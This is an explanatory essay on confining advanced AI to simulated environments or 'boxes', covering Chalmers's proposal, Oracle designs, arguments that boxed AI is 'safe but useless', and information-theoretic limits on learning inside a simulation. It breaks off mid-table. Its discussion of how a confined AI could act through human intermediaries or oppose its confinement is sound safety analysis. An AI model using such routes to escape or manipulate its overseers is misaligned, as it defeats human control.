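# Would an AI confined to a simulated environment still deliver its expected benefits?

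## What does it mean to confine an AI to a fake environment, and what is it expected to deliver?

A simulated environment, or fake environment, is a world inside a computer where an AI can act without directly affecting the real world. In a video game, for example, a player can burn down a village without damaging any real houses. Confining, or containing, an AI means keeping its actions, and sometimes its knowledge, within such an environment. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed this as a safety measure for AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. The AI could plan, experiment and build inside its own world, but its makers would give it no direct means of moving money, machinery or people outside.

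People want to confine an AI more capable than its makers because it could do irreversible damage if its aims differ from theirs. But a barrier strong enough to prevent that damage may also block the medicines, machines and income that the makers built the AI to provide. How serious this objection is depends on exactly what the barrier blocks, which "keep it in a simulation" does not specify.

### Chalmers's proposal

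The philosopher David Chalmers set out the idea on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference about machines more intelligent than people. The "singularity" here is an intelligence explosion. Once people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine can build an even better designer, and the process repeats. Chalmers called his talk "Simulation and the Singularity", as The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the event, and he used simulation in two ways.

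Chalmers proposed using a simulated world both to produce machine intelligence and to control it. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009) reports that he compared direct programming, brain emulation, learning and simulated evolution as routes to ever more intelligent machines, and considered evolution the most likely to succeed. Programs would live in a virtual world, and people would select the smartest, much as dog breeders select dogs. People could also monitor each new intelligence from outside and, according to The New Atlantis, terminate the undesirable ones. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reports that they could also adjust the world so that traits friendly to humans prospered. Wood recorded four rules from the slides: create AI in simulated worlds, leave no exits, allow no external input, and go slow.

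In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) divides safety measures into internal constraints, which shape what an AI values, and external constraints, which govern its relations with people. Virtual worlds are an external constraint. Unlike an AI with a robot body, an AI in a virtual world can't directly compete with humans for space and energy or physically hurt them. People can observe its behaviour and internal processing across many different environments before deciding whether to give it access to the real world.

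Chalmers proposed loosening the confinement in stages if the systems proved helpful. People would first allow limited communication, and later connect the systems to bodies in the real world and let them work on their own code. If the systems proved undesirable, people could leave them in isolation. Chalmers wrote that switching off a world full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing the simulation down instead, a milder response than reports of his talk describe. He judged a perfectly leakproof world impossible, "or at least pointless", and recommended an imperfect one for the early stages.

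Because Chalmers's plan is staged, confinement only postpones most of the benefits of a well-behaved AI. It forfeits the benefits of a badly behaved one, but few people would miss those. The counterpoint is far stronger against a plan in which the AI stays confined permanently, or in which nobody can ever be confident enough to release it.

Chalmers also noted that an AI in a virtual world is limited by the speed and capacity of the computer running it, and that simulating something like an entire physical world would take enormous processing power. A less demanding design gives the world a simple physics and runs the AIs' minds as separate programs, as many existing virtual worlds do. These limits didn't worry Chalmers much, since a slower intelligence explosion is easier to examine. They matter more to anyone who wants useful output from the AI, because a world with simple physics is an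 unpromising place to study complicated physics.

### Limits on action, knowledge and output

A plan to confine an AI can restrict what the AI does, what it knows about the real world, or what people take out of the simulation. In practice, a plan can impose one of these restrictions without the others, but they are easy to confuse because Chalmers's original proposal combined the first two and left the third to the observers' discretion.

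A change at OpenAI in October 2026 shows that a developer can restrict a model's actions a good deal while hardly restricting its knowledge. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, after a series of incidents, the company ended internet access during training for its frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. The models now work with a stored version of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A model can still read the stored pages about chemistry or contract law, but nothing it types into them reaches a live website.

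Chalmers wanted much tighter limits on knowledge. He advised against communicating with the AIs in the virtual world or giving them information about humans. From here on, "uninformed AI" means a confined AI that its makers also keep from learning about humans and the real world. No current language model comes close to this, because language models learn from human writing. Developers would have to build an uninformed AI another way, such as through the simulated evolution that Chalmers favoured in 2009, or train it only on material from an invented world.

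An output channel is any route by which what a confined AI does reaches people outside, such as a proof, an engine design, or a recording of how it treated its neighbours. The word "directly" in the definition of a simulated environment matters here, because an AI can also affect the world indirectly, through the people who use its output. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against superintelligence, gives the example of an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom people hope to obtain new technology. Alice will then carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, in effect becoming the AI's arms and legs. The example shows that an output channel can become a way of acting on the world, so a plan that restricts action but not output is weaker than it looks. It does not show that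 every output is dangerous, since some results are much easier to check than others.

### Four arrangements

Setting these limits at different levels gives four arrangements that people have in mind when they speak of an AI in a simulation.

| Arrangement | What the AI can act on | What it knows of the real world | What people take out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed system | Its own world only | Anything from nothing to a great deal | Nothing, not even observations |
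| Observed world with an uninformed AI | Its own world only | As little as the designers can manage | Observations, and any inventions they can copy |
| Informed AI whose designs or proofs are read | Its own workspace only | Human texts and scientific data | Proofs, designs, answers |
| Ordinary software sandbox | Files and programs that the operators allow | Whatever its training data contain | Whatever the operators choose, often including the trained model |

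A sealed system is a confined AI from which nothing comes out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a physical equivalent, computers under a dozen metres of concrete that nobody may approach. It is hard to imagine a company paying for one. The sealed system is worth defining mainly because critics of confinement often argue against it, and it is the easiest of the four to attack.

The observed world is closest to what Chalmers described. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a forum post, gives a fuller version, in which a community of AIs believe they are human. Information enters their world only when people construct it, and afterwards only flows out. The operators can pause and rewind events and listen to an AI's inner monologue. The post acknowledges that keeping the secret can make the AIs less useful. Designers might make computers weaker in the simulated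 world so that its residents take longer to invent AI of their own, but residents with bad computers are less help in developing better ones for us. The post suggests running several communities, including one where computers lag and the residents study brains, and another where brains are far more powerful and the residents study computers. In a comment below the post, its author adds that a world running slower than real time would not be much use. The proposal is best read as a design sketch, since none of it has been tried at anything like the scale imagined.

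An informed AI that produces designs or proofs for people to read fits present technology much better. It has a library, and perhaps also experimental data and programs for calculation. Nothing happens in the real world until a person decides to act on what it produces. Alice's case is of this kind, as is the less worrying case of a mathematician who receives a proof and checks it line by line.

The ordinary software sandbox is the only one of the four in routine use. It is a restricted area of a computer where a program can run without touching the rest of the machine or the network, and it doesn't have to resemble a world. OpenAI's stored web is a recent example. Confinement in such a sandbox is usually temporary, because a company trains a model inside it and later sells access to the model outside. The model's commercial success is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would fare if it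 had to stay inside permanently, and even weaker evidence of how an uninformed one would.

Another term, "closed setting", applies across all four. It means a task environment that supplies its own feedback, such as a game with a score or a proof checker, which is a program that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical argument. A setting is closed if the AI can find out whether it has succeeded without anyone running a laboratory test or asking a customer, regardless of how much the AI knows about the outside world.

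Theodore Sturgeon's 1941 story "Microcosmic God" is an early fictional version of the whole scheme. A biochemist named Kidder can improve other people's ideas but cannot come up with new ones, so he creates the Neoterics, tiny intelligent beings who live in an isolated artificial environment and pass through many generations in a short time. He forces groups of them to compete, which produces the inventions he wants. Because he sends them instructions by teletype, they are not completely cut off from the outside world or unaware of it. Kidder's banker, rather than the Neoterics, starts the trouble when he takes their design for a new power source and tries to seize Kidder's island.

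The story also skips the hardest part of the problem. Sturgeon's miniature world is made of real matter, so whatever works inside it should work outside. A simulated environment contains only the physics its programmers wrote into it.

### What people expect to gain

Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion. We need to sort these benefits before asking which ones a confined AI could still deliver, because they require very different things from the outside world.

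Mathematical and computational results include proofs, algorithms and working programs. They consist entirely of information, and a computer can often check them. To produce them, an AI may need only a clear statement of the problem from outside the simulation.

Discoveries about nature include new medicines, materials and machines as well as basic science. Here the AI's output is a claim about the real world, which may be wrong. The simulation gap is the loss of performance when something that works in a simulation is tried in reality. A walking robot that has practised only on a simulated floor may fall over on a carpet because the programmers left out some detail of how carpets behave. A molecule that binds its target in a computer model can fail in a patient for a similar reason.

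Economic services are the work that people and companies pay for, such as answering customers, managing accounts, negotiating, and running a warehouse. Much of this work consists of acting on the real world or responding to it, and serving simulated customers brings in no revenue. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that an AI that can read email and use the web can generate more profit.

Unlike the other expected benefits, evidence about the AI's own safety is something a confined AI could deliver without inventing or selling anything. A simulated environment is a test bed when it is used to learn how an AI behaves rather than to obtain products from it. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes such a test bed in detail. Agents with no knowledge of our world would grow up in a simulated one, and panels of human judges would score how well the agents served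 the interests of others. In one final test, the winning agent would have to choose between giving up its life to revive all the others and keeping permanent power for itself.

The retained share is the fraction of an unconfined AI's benefits that a confined one still delivers. It can be written as a weighted average over the four kinds of benefit:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄

Each w is the share of the unconfined AI's total benefit that comes from one kind of benefit, so the four weights add up to 1. Each r is the fraction of that kind that survives confinement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematics and computing make up 10% of the total, discoveries about nature 40%, economic services 45% and safety evidence 5%, and that confinement preserves all of the mathematics and computing, all of the safety evidence, half of the discoveries and a tenth of the services. Then R = 0.10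 + 0.20 + 0.045 + 0.05, or roughly 40%. If services instead make up 65% of the total and discoveries 20%, the same confinement preserves about 32%.

So two people can agree about everything a confined AI can do and still disagree about whether it is worth building, because they value its outputs differently. The formula also handles safety evidence a little awkwardly. An unconfined AI produces such evidence too, but some of it may come from accidents, so a confined AI could plausibly deliver more of this one benefit, which would make r₄ greater than 1.

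## Is a fully sealed AI useless by definition?

For a sealed system, every r in the formula for the retained share is zero, because nothing that the AI proves or designs ever reaches anyone outside. Chalmers gave the argument for this in 2010, in a few sentences that amount to the following:

1. An AI is useful or interesting to us only if it has some effect on us.
2. At a minimum, we have to be able to observe it.
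3. When we observe a simulated world, information leaves that world and affects us.
4. Nothing at all leaves a truly leakproof world.
5. Therefore nobody can observe a truly leakproof world, and it is of no use to us.

Anyone who looks inside breaks the seal, hence Chalmers's verdict of "impossible, or at least pointless".

The "effects" that premise 4 rules out must be information about what happens inside the computer, since even a sealed computer would use electricity. "Useful to us" is also narrower than "good". If the residents of a sealed world were conscious and enjoyed their lives, somebody might think the world worth running for their sake, even though it would be of no use to us.

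With those readings the argument is sound, but it applies to very little, because it shows only that a system with no output is useless. In Wood's account of the 2009 talk, Chalmers wanted people to watch the simulation, provided that the AIs inside could not discern how the watchers reacted. In a comment below Wood's report, Darren Reynolds said that a leakproof simulation lets no information out, and asked what the point of running it would be. That is a fair question about a fully sealed system, but Chalmers had not recommended one.

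### The stronger argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with no influence on the world is "safe but useless". They go further and argue that people lose the safety as soon as they allow the AI enough influence to be useful. The Alice example illustrates this. Once Alice builds things she doesn't understand, the AI is acting through her, and it could have her build a weapon as well as a cure.

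Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Alice could build something harmful without the AI talking her into anything. Even if she is entirely loyal and suspicious of every page, she can't tell from the plans what the thing she builds will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much more ambitious than Chalmers's and needs an additional claim. A fully sealed system is neither useful nor dangerous, and Chalmers's argument concerns only that case. Yudkowsky and Soares also need danger to rise at least as fast as usefulness once the system has an output channel, so that no channel is very useful but only slightly dangerous. A single such channel would refute the general claim.

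### Short answers

Even very short outputs might be useful. Ten bits, or answers to ten yes-or-no questions, can pick out one possibility from 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because each answer halves the number remaining.

Suppose engineers have drawn up 1,024 turbine blade designs, all of which they understand and would be willing to build. Testing one blade for durability takes a week, so testing all of them in turn would take nearly twenty years. A confined AI studies the drawings and outputs the number 613. The engineers lose a week if they test blade 613 and it fails, but if it meets their target, ten bits of output have saved them up to two decades of work.

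A free-form blueprint is far larger. A one-megabyte file, which is small for an engineering drawing, contains 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that size, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nobody can check in advance that each would be safe to build, the way the engineers checked their 1,024 blades.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, base a design on this difference. An Oracle is an AI that may only answer questions, and their "low-bandwidth" Oracle may choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. They conclude that it can be both safe and useful, even if it is arbitrarily intelligent and opposed to its confinement. In one of their examples, a funder asks which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. Because one project's success is hard to judge without a comparison, the funder pays for both the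 Oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the Oracle according to how much better its choice did.

Short answers can still cause trouble. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They can safely ask for the answer in two 5-bit halves if they can check the first before requesting the second. If they can't, two halves that are harmless separately may be harmful together. The worst questions are those where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, as when investors rush to buy a share it has picked.

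Most of the value in the turbine example came from the engineers, who had to invent all 1,024 blades themselves. An AI limited to ten bits can't give them a blade design that nobody had thought of. So a narrow channel can be very valuable, but only to people who have already done much of the work.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, sets no limit on length. Its makers switch the system off before anyone reads its answer, so that it gains nothing from the answer's effect on readers. Taken alone, this would make the Oracle useless for a reason unrelated to Chalmers's, since it would have no incentive to be right either. The makers therefore arrange that on a few random occasions nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the prediction instead. The reward is

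reward = I × S(F, o)

where I equals 1 on the hidden occasions and 0 on all others, F is the quantity that the Oracle has to predict, o is its answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest when the answer is exactly right. Since only the hidden occasions pay, the Oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their toy economy, publishing a prediction changes the result, so a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the Oracle publicly predicts 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were public. People who use such an Oracle get the answer to a slightly different question from the one they care about, which makes it less useful but far from useless.

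The weak point of the counterfactual Oracle is the assumption that it pursues the reward its makers set. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect very capable AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argues that training does not reliably produce such an AI. If he is right, the design is no longer guaranteed to be safe. A vetted list of answers is more robust, because it limits what the system can output whatever goal it pursues.

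### Answers that people can check

Length matters much less when people can check an answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the standard example. Finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed solution takes a split second. Writing down one of those primes takes about 3,300 bits, over three hundred times as many bits as the number of a turbine blade. But the product has only one pair of prime factors, so an AI that must pass the check cannot choose what it outputs.

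Checking shows that the answer is correct, but not that it is harmless. Internet security depends on this kind of factoring being infeasible, so a correct answer could do a lot of damage. But the person who asked knows exactly what the answer can be used for, and Alice's difficulty is that she lacks this knowledge.

A mathematical proof leaves the AI more freedom, because one theorem can have many proofs. People can remove that freedom by not reading the proof. Yudkowsky and alexei's *Relevant limited AI* describes a set-up in which the AI passes its proof to a simple checking program, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then throws the proof away. The people outside receive only one bit, though the proof may be a billion bits long. If the checker is sound and outputs 1, they know that the theorem follows from the axioms, even if no human could have proved it. Mathematicians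 would lose the ideas in the proof, which are often what they most want, but they'd have a result they can rely on without anyone having to act on the AI's instructions. AI systems have already produced machine-checked proofs.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a forum post written in response to *AGI Ruin*, tries to extend the method to technology. In its scheme, people state a problem mathematically and a confined AI supplies answers with checkable proofs. Enough yes-or-no answers, each ruling out some possibilities, would specify a whole design. But a one-megabyte blueprint would take about eight million answers, so the channel would no longer be narrow. Safety would have to come from the mathematical statement of the problem, because any design that satisfied it would need to be acceptable. Writing such a statement is conceivable for a computer chip, but for a medicine it would mean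 defining mathematically every harm the drug must not do to the body.

Putting size and checkability side by side shows why neither is a good measure of danger by itself.

| Output | Approximate size | How people check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among 1,024 vetted designs | 10 bits | They vet the list beforehand and test the chosen design | Whether another design was better |
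| A prime factor of a 2,000-digit number | 3,300 bits | They divide | Nothing about correctness |
| Formal proof of a stated theorem | Thousands of bits to billions | A small program checks every step | Whether the theorem says what they meant |
| Blueprint of a machine nobody understands | Millions of bits or more | They build it and test what they think of testing | Any harm they didn't think of |

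### The most wanted outputs

Yudkowsky in effect replies that the outputs people most want are all in the bottom row. His general argument, in *AGI Ruin*, is that an AI's output passes through the real world before it has consequences, and people don't know enough about the real world to trace them. He argues that an AI would have to be much weaker than humans in a field for people to foresee every effect of its plans there. He concludes that no output can both save the world and be "humanly checkable" beforehand.

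His example is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who saw the complete design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they hadn't discovered.

Yudkowsky's example is good, but it supports less than he wants. A thirteenth-century owner could build the machine, hold a hand in front of it and confirm that the air was cold, but couldn't work out from the drawings whether the fluid in the pipes was poisonous. People can often check that a machine does what they asked for without understanding it, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder.

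Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI could well disempower humanity, rejects the claim about checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in nearly every field of research and development people find it far easier to verify work than to produce it. This experience counts against the idea that people can never check what they couldn't have invented. But most of it comes from people checking the work of other people, who are about as clever as they are and usually want the product to work. Nobody knows how well it carries over to an inventor far more capable than the checker, with aims of its own.

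Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, doubts that people can reliably evaluate even household goods. Buyers can easily check some properties of most products, but rarely everything that matters. A chair may seem fine in the shop but be slightly the wrong height for the desk, and the owner works out much later why his neck hurts. Wentworth and Christiano have themselves argued at length over whether single-hose portable air conditioners are any good. A commenter on the post adds hydrogenated vegetable oil to a list of inventions whose faults emerged only after people had made and sold them.

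A formal proof doesn't always help either. Wentworth imagines an AI that proves a particular fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't verify the proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are right. Several commenters object that a buyer can tell a chair is comfortable without being able to make one, and that a chair with hidden faults is still worth having, so a product can be very useful even if the buyer can't check it perfectly. This answers Wentworth for chairs, where an overlooked fault gives someone a sore neck, but it is a weaker answer for a machine whose overlooked fault might kill millions of people.

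Current AI is strongest at work that is easy to check. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the gap between solving and verifying has become one of the field's most important ideas, now that reinforcement learning works in general. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so it needs a way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tests by the evaluation nonprofit METR in which models did worse on work that calls for judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the results useful. A rule that released only checkable work from the sealed environment would therefore sacrifice less benefit today than it might later, because much of the work it would block isn't yet very good.

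### Useless for what?

The two sides also disagree about what counts as "useless". Yudkowsky and alexei accept that their proof-only AI would give people trustworthy knowledge about which theorems have proofs. They object that nobody has a plan for using that knowledge to prevent a catastrophe, particularly as other developers would go on building less restricted systems. Christiano disputes this standard, arguing that no single output has to save the world because many smaller contributions, such as progress in alignment research or a convincing demonstration of the danger, can together reduce the risk.

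Either way, an AI that can't help avert a catastrophe can still be very valuable by the ordinary standards of science and industry. A mathematics department would be satisfied with an AI that only produced proofs, even if a company that had paid for one might be disappointed.

Yudkowsky and Soares's general claim is therefore wrong, since a checked proof and a choice among vetted designs are both useful and fairly safe. Their argument still holds for inventions that people can't understand well enough to rule out serious harm. If people refuse to build those inventions, they give up whatever part of the AI's value lies in them, and if they build them anyway, confinement gives them little protection. How much of the AI's value lies in such inventions depends on facts about medicine, engineering and commerce, not on the definition of a sealed system.

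## Can an AI inside a simulation learn anything new about the real world?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined software beings who are cut off from the outside but know the computation that runs their world. They would have no reason to search for a theory of everything, a single set of laws from which all of physics follows, because they would already know it. Hutter also gives the discovery of new physics as an example of something "harder or impossible" in a virtual world.

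The residents' theory would be complete, but it would describe the simulation rather than the real world. Suppose the programmers make water boil at 100 °C everywhere and forget about air pressure. An AI that boiled water at different altitudes in the simulation would correctly conclude that altitude makes no difference there, but at the top of the real Everest, water boils at about 70 °C. If the programmers had included air pressure, the AI could have discovered its effect on the boiling point, but the programmers would already have known about air pressure.

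This suggests that nothing can come out of a simulation unless somebody put it in. Information theory supports the suggestion, up to a point.

### A ceiling set by the data

The relevant result is the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the real world. Let D be everything the designers give the AI, including recorded data and the code of the simulation, and let A be whatever the AI outputs. If W can affect A only by way of D, then

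I(A; W) ≤ I(D; W)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However intelligent the AI is, its output can't be more informative about the fact than the designers' data were.

Take a farmer who wants to know whether there is water under a field. Before any survey the odds are even, so the farmer's uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. An old survey reported water, and surveys of that type are right 80% of the time, whether or not there is any water. The uncertainty that remains is

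H(0.8) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

so the old survey supplies 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. An AI that knows nothing else about the field can do no better than repeat the survey's answer, and it will be right 80% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, its answers would carry at least 1 − H(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits, nearly twice what it had received.

Simulating the field doesn't help. If the designers build a detailed copy and put water in it because the survey reported water, the AI can drill a thousand simulated wells and strike water every time, but the chance of water under the real field will still be 80%. If the farmer instead pays for a new survey that is right 95% of the time, that survey supplies 0.71 bits of information. A farmer who is bad at statistics but has the new survey will predict whether there is water more accurately than a superintelligence that has only the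 old one.

The ceiling depends on what the AI knows, and restricting its actions doesn't lower it directly. An AI that can't act on the outside world but reads every new experimental result has the same ceiling as a free AI that reads the same results, although the free AI could also collect more results itself. An uninformed AI has a very low ceiling because D contains so little about the real world. The ceiling rises whenever people try one of the AI's suggestions and tell it what happened, since each report is new data.

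### Consequences nobody has worked out

The main reply to this argument is that people have worked out very few of the consequences of what they already know. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages are useless to someone who can't break the code. But the inequality uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of information, by which they are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

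Xu and colleagues therefore define a measure that depends on what the reader can compute:

I_V(D → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W | D)

Here V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader, and H_V is the uncertainty that remains when the reader uses the best of them, measured first without the data and then with it. Decrypting a message does not change Shannon's measure, but it raises the usable information from roughly zero to a worthwhile amount.

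Suppose the farmer has the old survey only as an encrypted file that he or she can't open. The farmer can then do no better than toss a coin, and will be right 50% of the time. An AI that breaks the encryption raises this to 80% without anybody making a new measurement. It can't raise it to 90%, for the same reason as before.

Xu and colleagues describe their measure of usable information as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to examine datasets, says that processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information. This is the better description, because Xu and colleagues also show that if data are statistically independent of a fact, they contain no usable information about it. Computation can't change that, because anything an AI calculates from those data alone is also independent of the fact.

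Still, an AI can learn a surprising amount from computation alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules without seeing any human games. It became better than any human player, and storing what it had learned about tactics, openings and the value of pieces took megabytes of learned numbers. Yet by classical measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions.

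Finzi and colleagues conclude that the classical measures go wrong because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their own measure, epiplexity, gives the observer a time limit. Among all the programs that run within the limit, they look for the program P that makes this sum as small as possible for the data X:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can learn from the data. The second term measures what still looks random.

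Finzi and colleagues tested this on elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest simulated worlds. Each world is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends only on its own state and the states of its two neighbours, so only 256 rules are possible. The researchers ran three of the rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The three rules are equally short, but the amount the models could learn from them was very different. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted as well as possible, because the behaviour is periodic and there is little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high.

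In a further experiment with rule 54, what there was to learn also depended on the observer's computing power. Models without enough of it to work through every step apparently learned to recognise travelling patterns and what happens when these collide. Above a certain level of computing power, models that could apply the rule repeatedly did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had found the short rule itself. Human scientists are mostly in the position of the weaker models, and study cells and storms because they can't follow every atom.

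Hutter's residents would therefore still have plenty of science to do. They would know the laws of their world only as a beginner knows the rules of chess. Hutter points out that chess has a perfect strategy, which a player could in principle find by searching every line of play to the end, but that the search is far too large to carry out. By contrast, anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly.

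Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, regardless of what the structure is about, and Finzi and colleagues warn that this structure may be irrelevant to any particular task. An AI that mastered rule 54 would have learned real mathematics, but that would help a chemist only if chemicals behaved like rule 54. The AI can learn about real chemicals by exploring its world only if the designers program that world with real laws.

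### Thinking without a laboratory

The cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen, in a commentary on Chalmers's paper, argued that an AI imprisoned in a virtual world could not become intelligent, because intelligence depends on a body's interaction with its surroundings. Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are essential, designers can include them by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or by simulating a brain along with its physical and cultural environment. The simulation would take more computing power, but Chalmers saw no further obstacle. He still allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment in a rough timetable for reaching human-level AI through brain simulation.

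Chalmers has the stronger argument here. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess with no body and only a board for surroundings, so a closed setting can produce at least narrow skill. Language models do a lot of intellectual work without bodies, although they learn from the writings of people who have them. But Chalmers's reply shows only that a confined AI could be intelligent. A rich environment contains what its designers know about bodies, kitchens and customs. An AI could learn to reason very well there and still be wrong about how water boils on Everest.

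The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Thinkism*, grants that people can build machines as smart as themselves, and probably smarter ones, but he rejects "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his view, no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expects people to build simulations of cells that run much faster than real cells, but he points out that they would have to test the simulations against real cells, which can't be hurried.

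Kelly's argument rests on both data and time, but the point about time does little to show that confinement reduces an AI's benefits. If a trial of a life-extending drug takes thirty years, it takes thirty years for a free AI too. Slow experiments limit what any AI can deliver, so they need not reduce the retained share, which compares a confined AI with a free one. They could even make the loss from confinement look smaller, because an AI that spends most of its time waiting for results loses little if people have to run the experiments for it. Hutter describes the same situation from the AI's side. If an agent speeds up while its environment doesn't, it has longer to think about each observation but receives less information per hour of its own time.

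The point about data is more serious, though Kelly mostly asserts it without arguing for it. One reader commented on his essay that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already use detailed digital models of their subjects, and that experimenting on such a model is a form of thinking. He or she admitted that a model wouldn't cover everything, but called it "a shortcut to new understanding".

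In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data. He calls gathering data "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". He thinks that believers in the singularity have drawn the wrong conclusions from chess, in which programs kept improving long after one of them beat Garry Kasparov. A chess program can practise against itself because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly, which it can do for very little else in life.

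Another reader there suggested that one language model might act as a game master, describing a world to a second AI that tries things out in it. The second AI would get some practice, but the data-processing inequality applies here as it did to the survey, so its lessons could be no more accurate than the game master's picture of the world. The reader also worried that the game master might treat fiction as fact, so that events unfolded as they do in films.

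A third reader partly disagreed with Lee, expecting a superintelligence to build more accurate and efficient simulations than human scientists can, but accepted that it would still need external data. So this reader and Lee differ mainly about how much a superintelligence could learn from the same measurements.

Lee's argument is convincing for simulations that depend on measurements of the specific thing being studied, such as one patient's liver or the habits of shoppers in one town. It is weaker for simulations built from general laws. A modest number of measurements can establish a law that covers an enormous number of unmeasured cases. For example, astronomers can already calculate that the Moon will cover the Sun over Cornwall in September 2090.

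### How far a little data goes

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn vastly more than people do from the same measurements. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night, the stars begin to change one at a time. Each second, one star becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, and this goes on for about a month and a half. Treated as ones and zeros, the changes come to 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photo.

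The planet's best minds notice that neighbouring groups of bits are similar and that the message almost repeats every 16,384 bits. They work out that it is a picture on a grid, then infer the physics of the universe it shows, which has five dimensions of space. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the time the senders try to teach humanity their word for "rock", humanity has long since worked out most of their physics and is guessing about their evolution and psychology.

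Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can deduce from it. One extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and it provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But four million bits allow up to four million such halvings. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear there is a limit, they assume it must be fairly low. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the data-processing inequality alone makes a confined AI useless, because the designers' data may well support far more conclusions than the designers have noticed.

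However, the physicists in *That Alien Message* cannot settle on a theory from the first picture alone. A planet full of geniuses studies it for ten years and ends up with two rival theories, one involving the five-dimensional space and the other a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which arrive in about two minutes, are enough to decide between them. The third picture, the first to contain information about acceleration, forces a major revision of the physicists' equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The story is fiction, though, and Yudkowsky chose how easy the senders' universe would be to decipher.

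Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling object would have Einstein's theory of gravity among its candidate explanations by the third frame, though perhaps not as the favourite. Even if he is right, the AI wouldn't yet know which candidate was correct. If an AI prints both "there is water under the field" and "there is no water under the field", one of the statements is true, but a farmer who reads them still doesn't know whether there is water. A short list of good candidates would be much more useful, provided that someone outside the simulation can test them.

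### Three kinds of question

What a confined AI can find out about the real world therefore depends on what sort of question people ask it.

| Kind of question | Example | What the AI needs | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences of known laws | When the Moon will next cover the Sun over Cornwall | The laws and the starting conditions | The calculation is too long |
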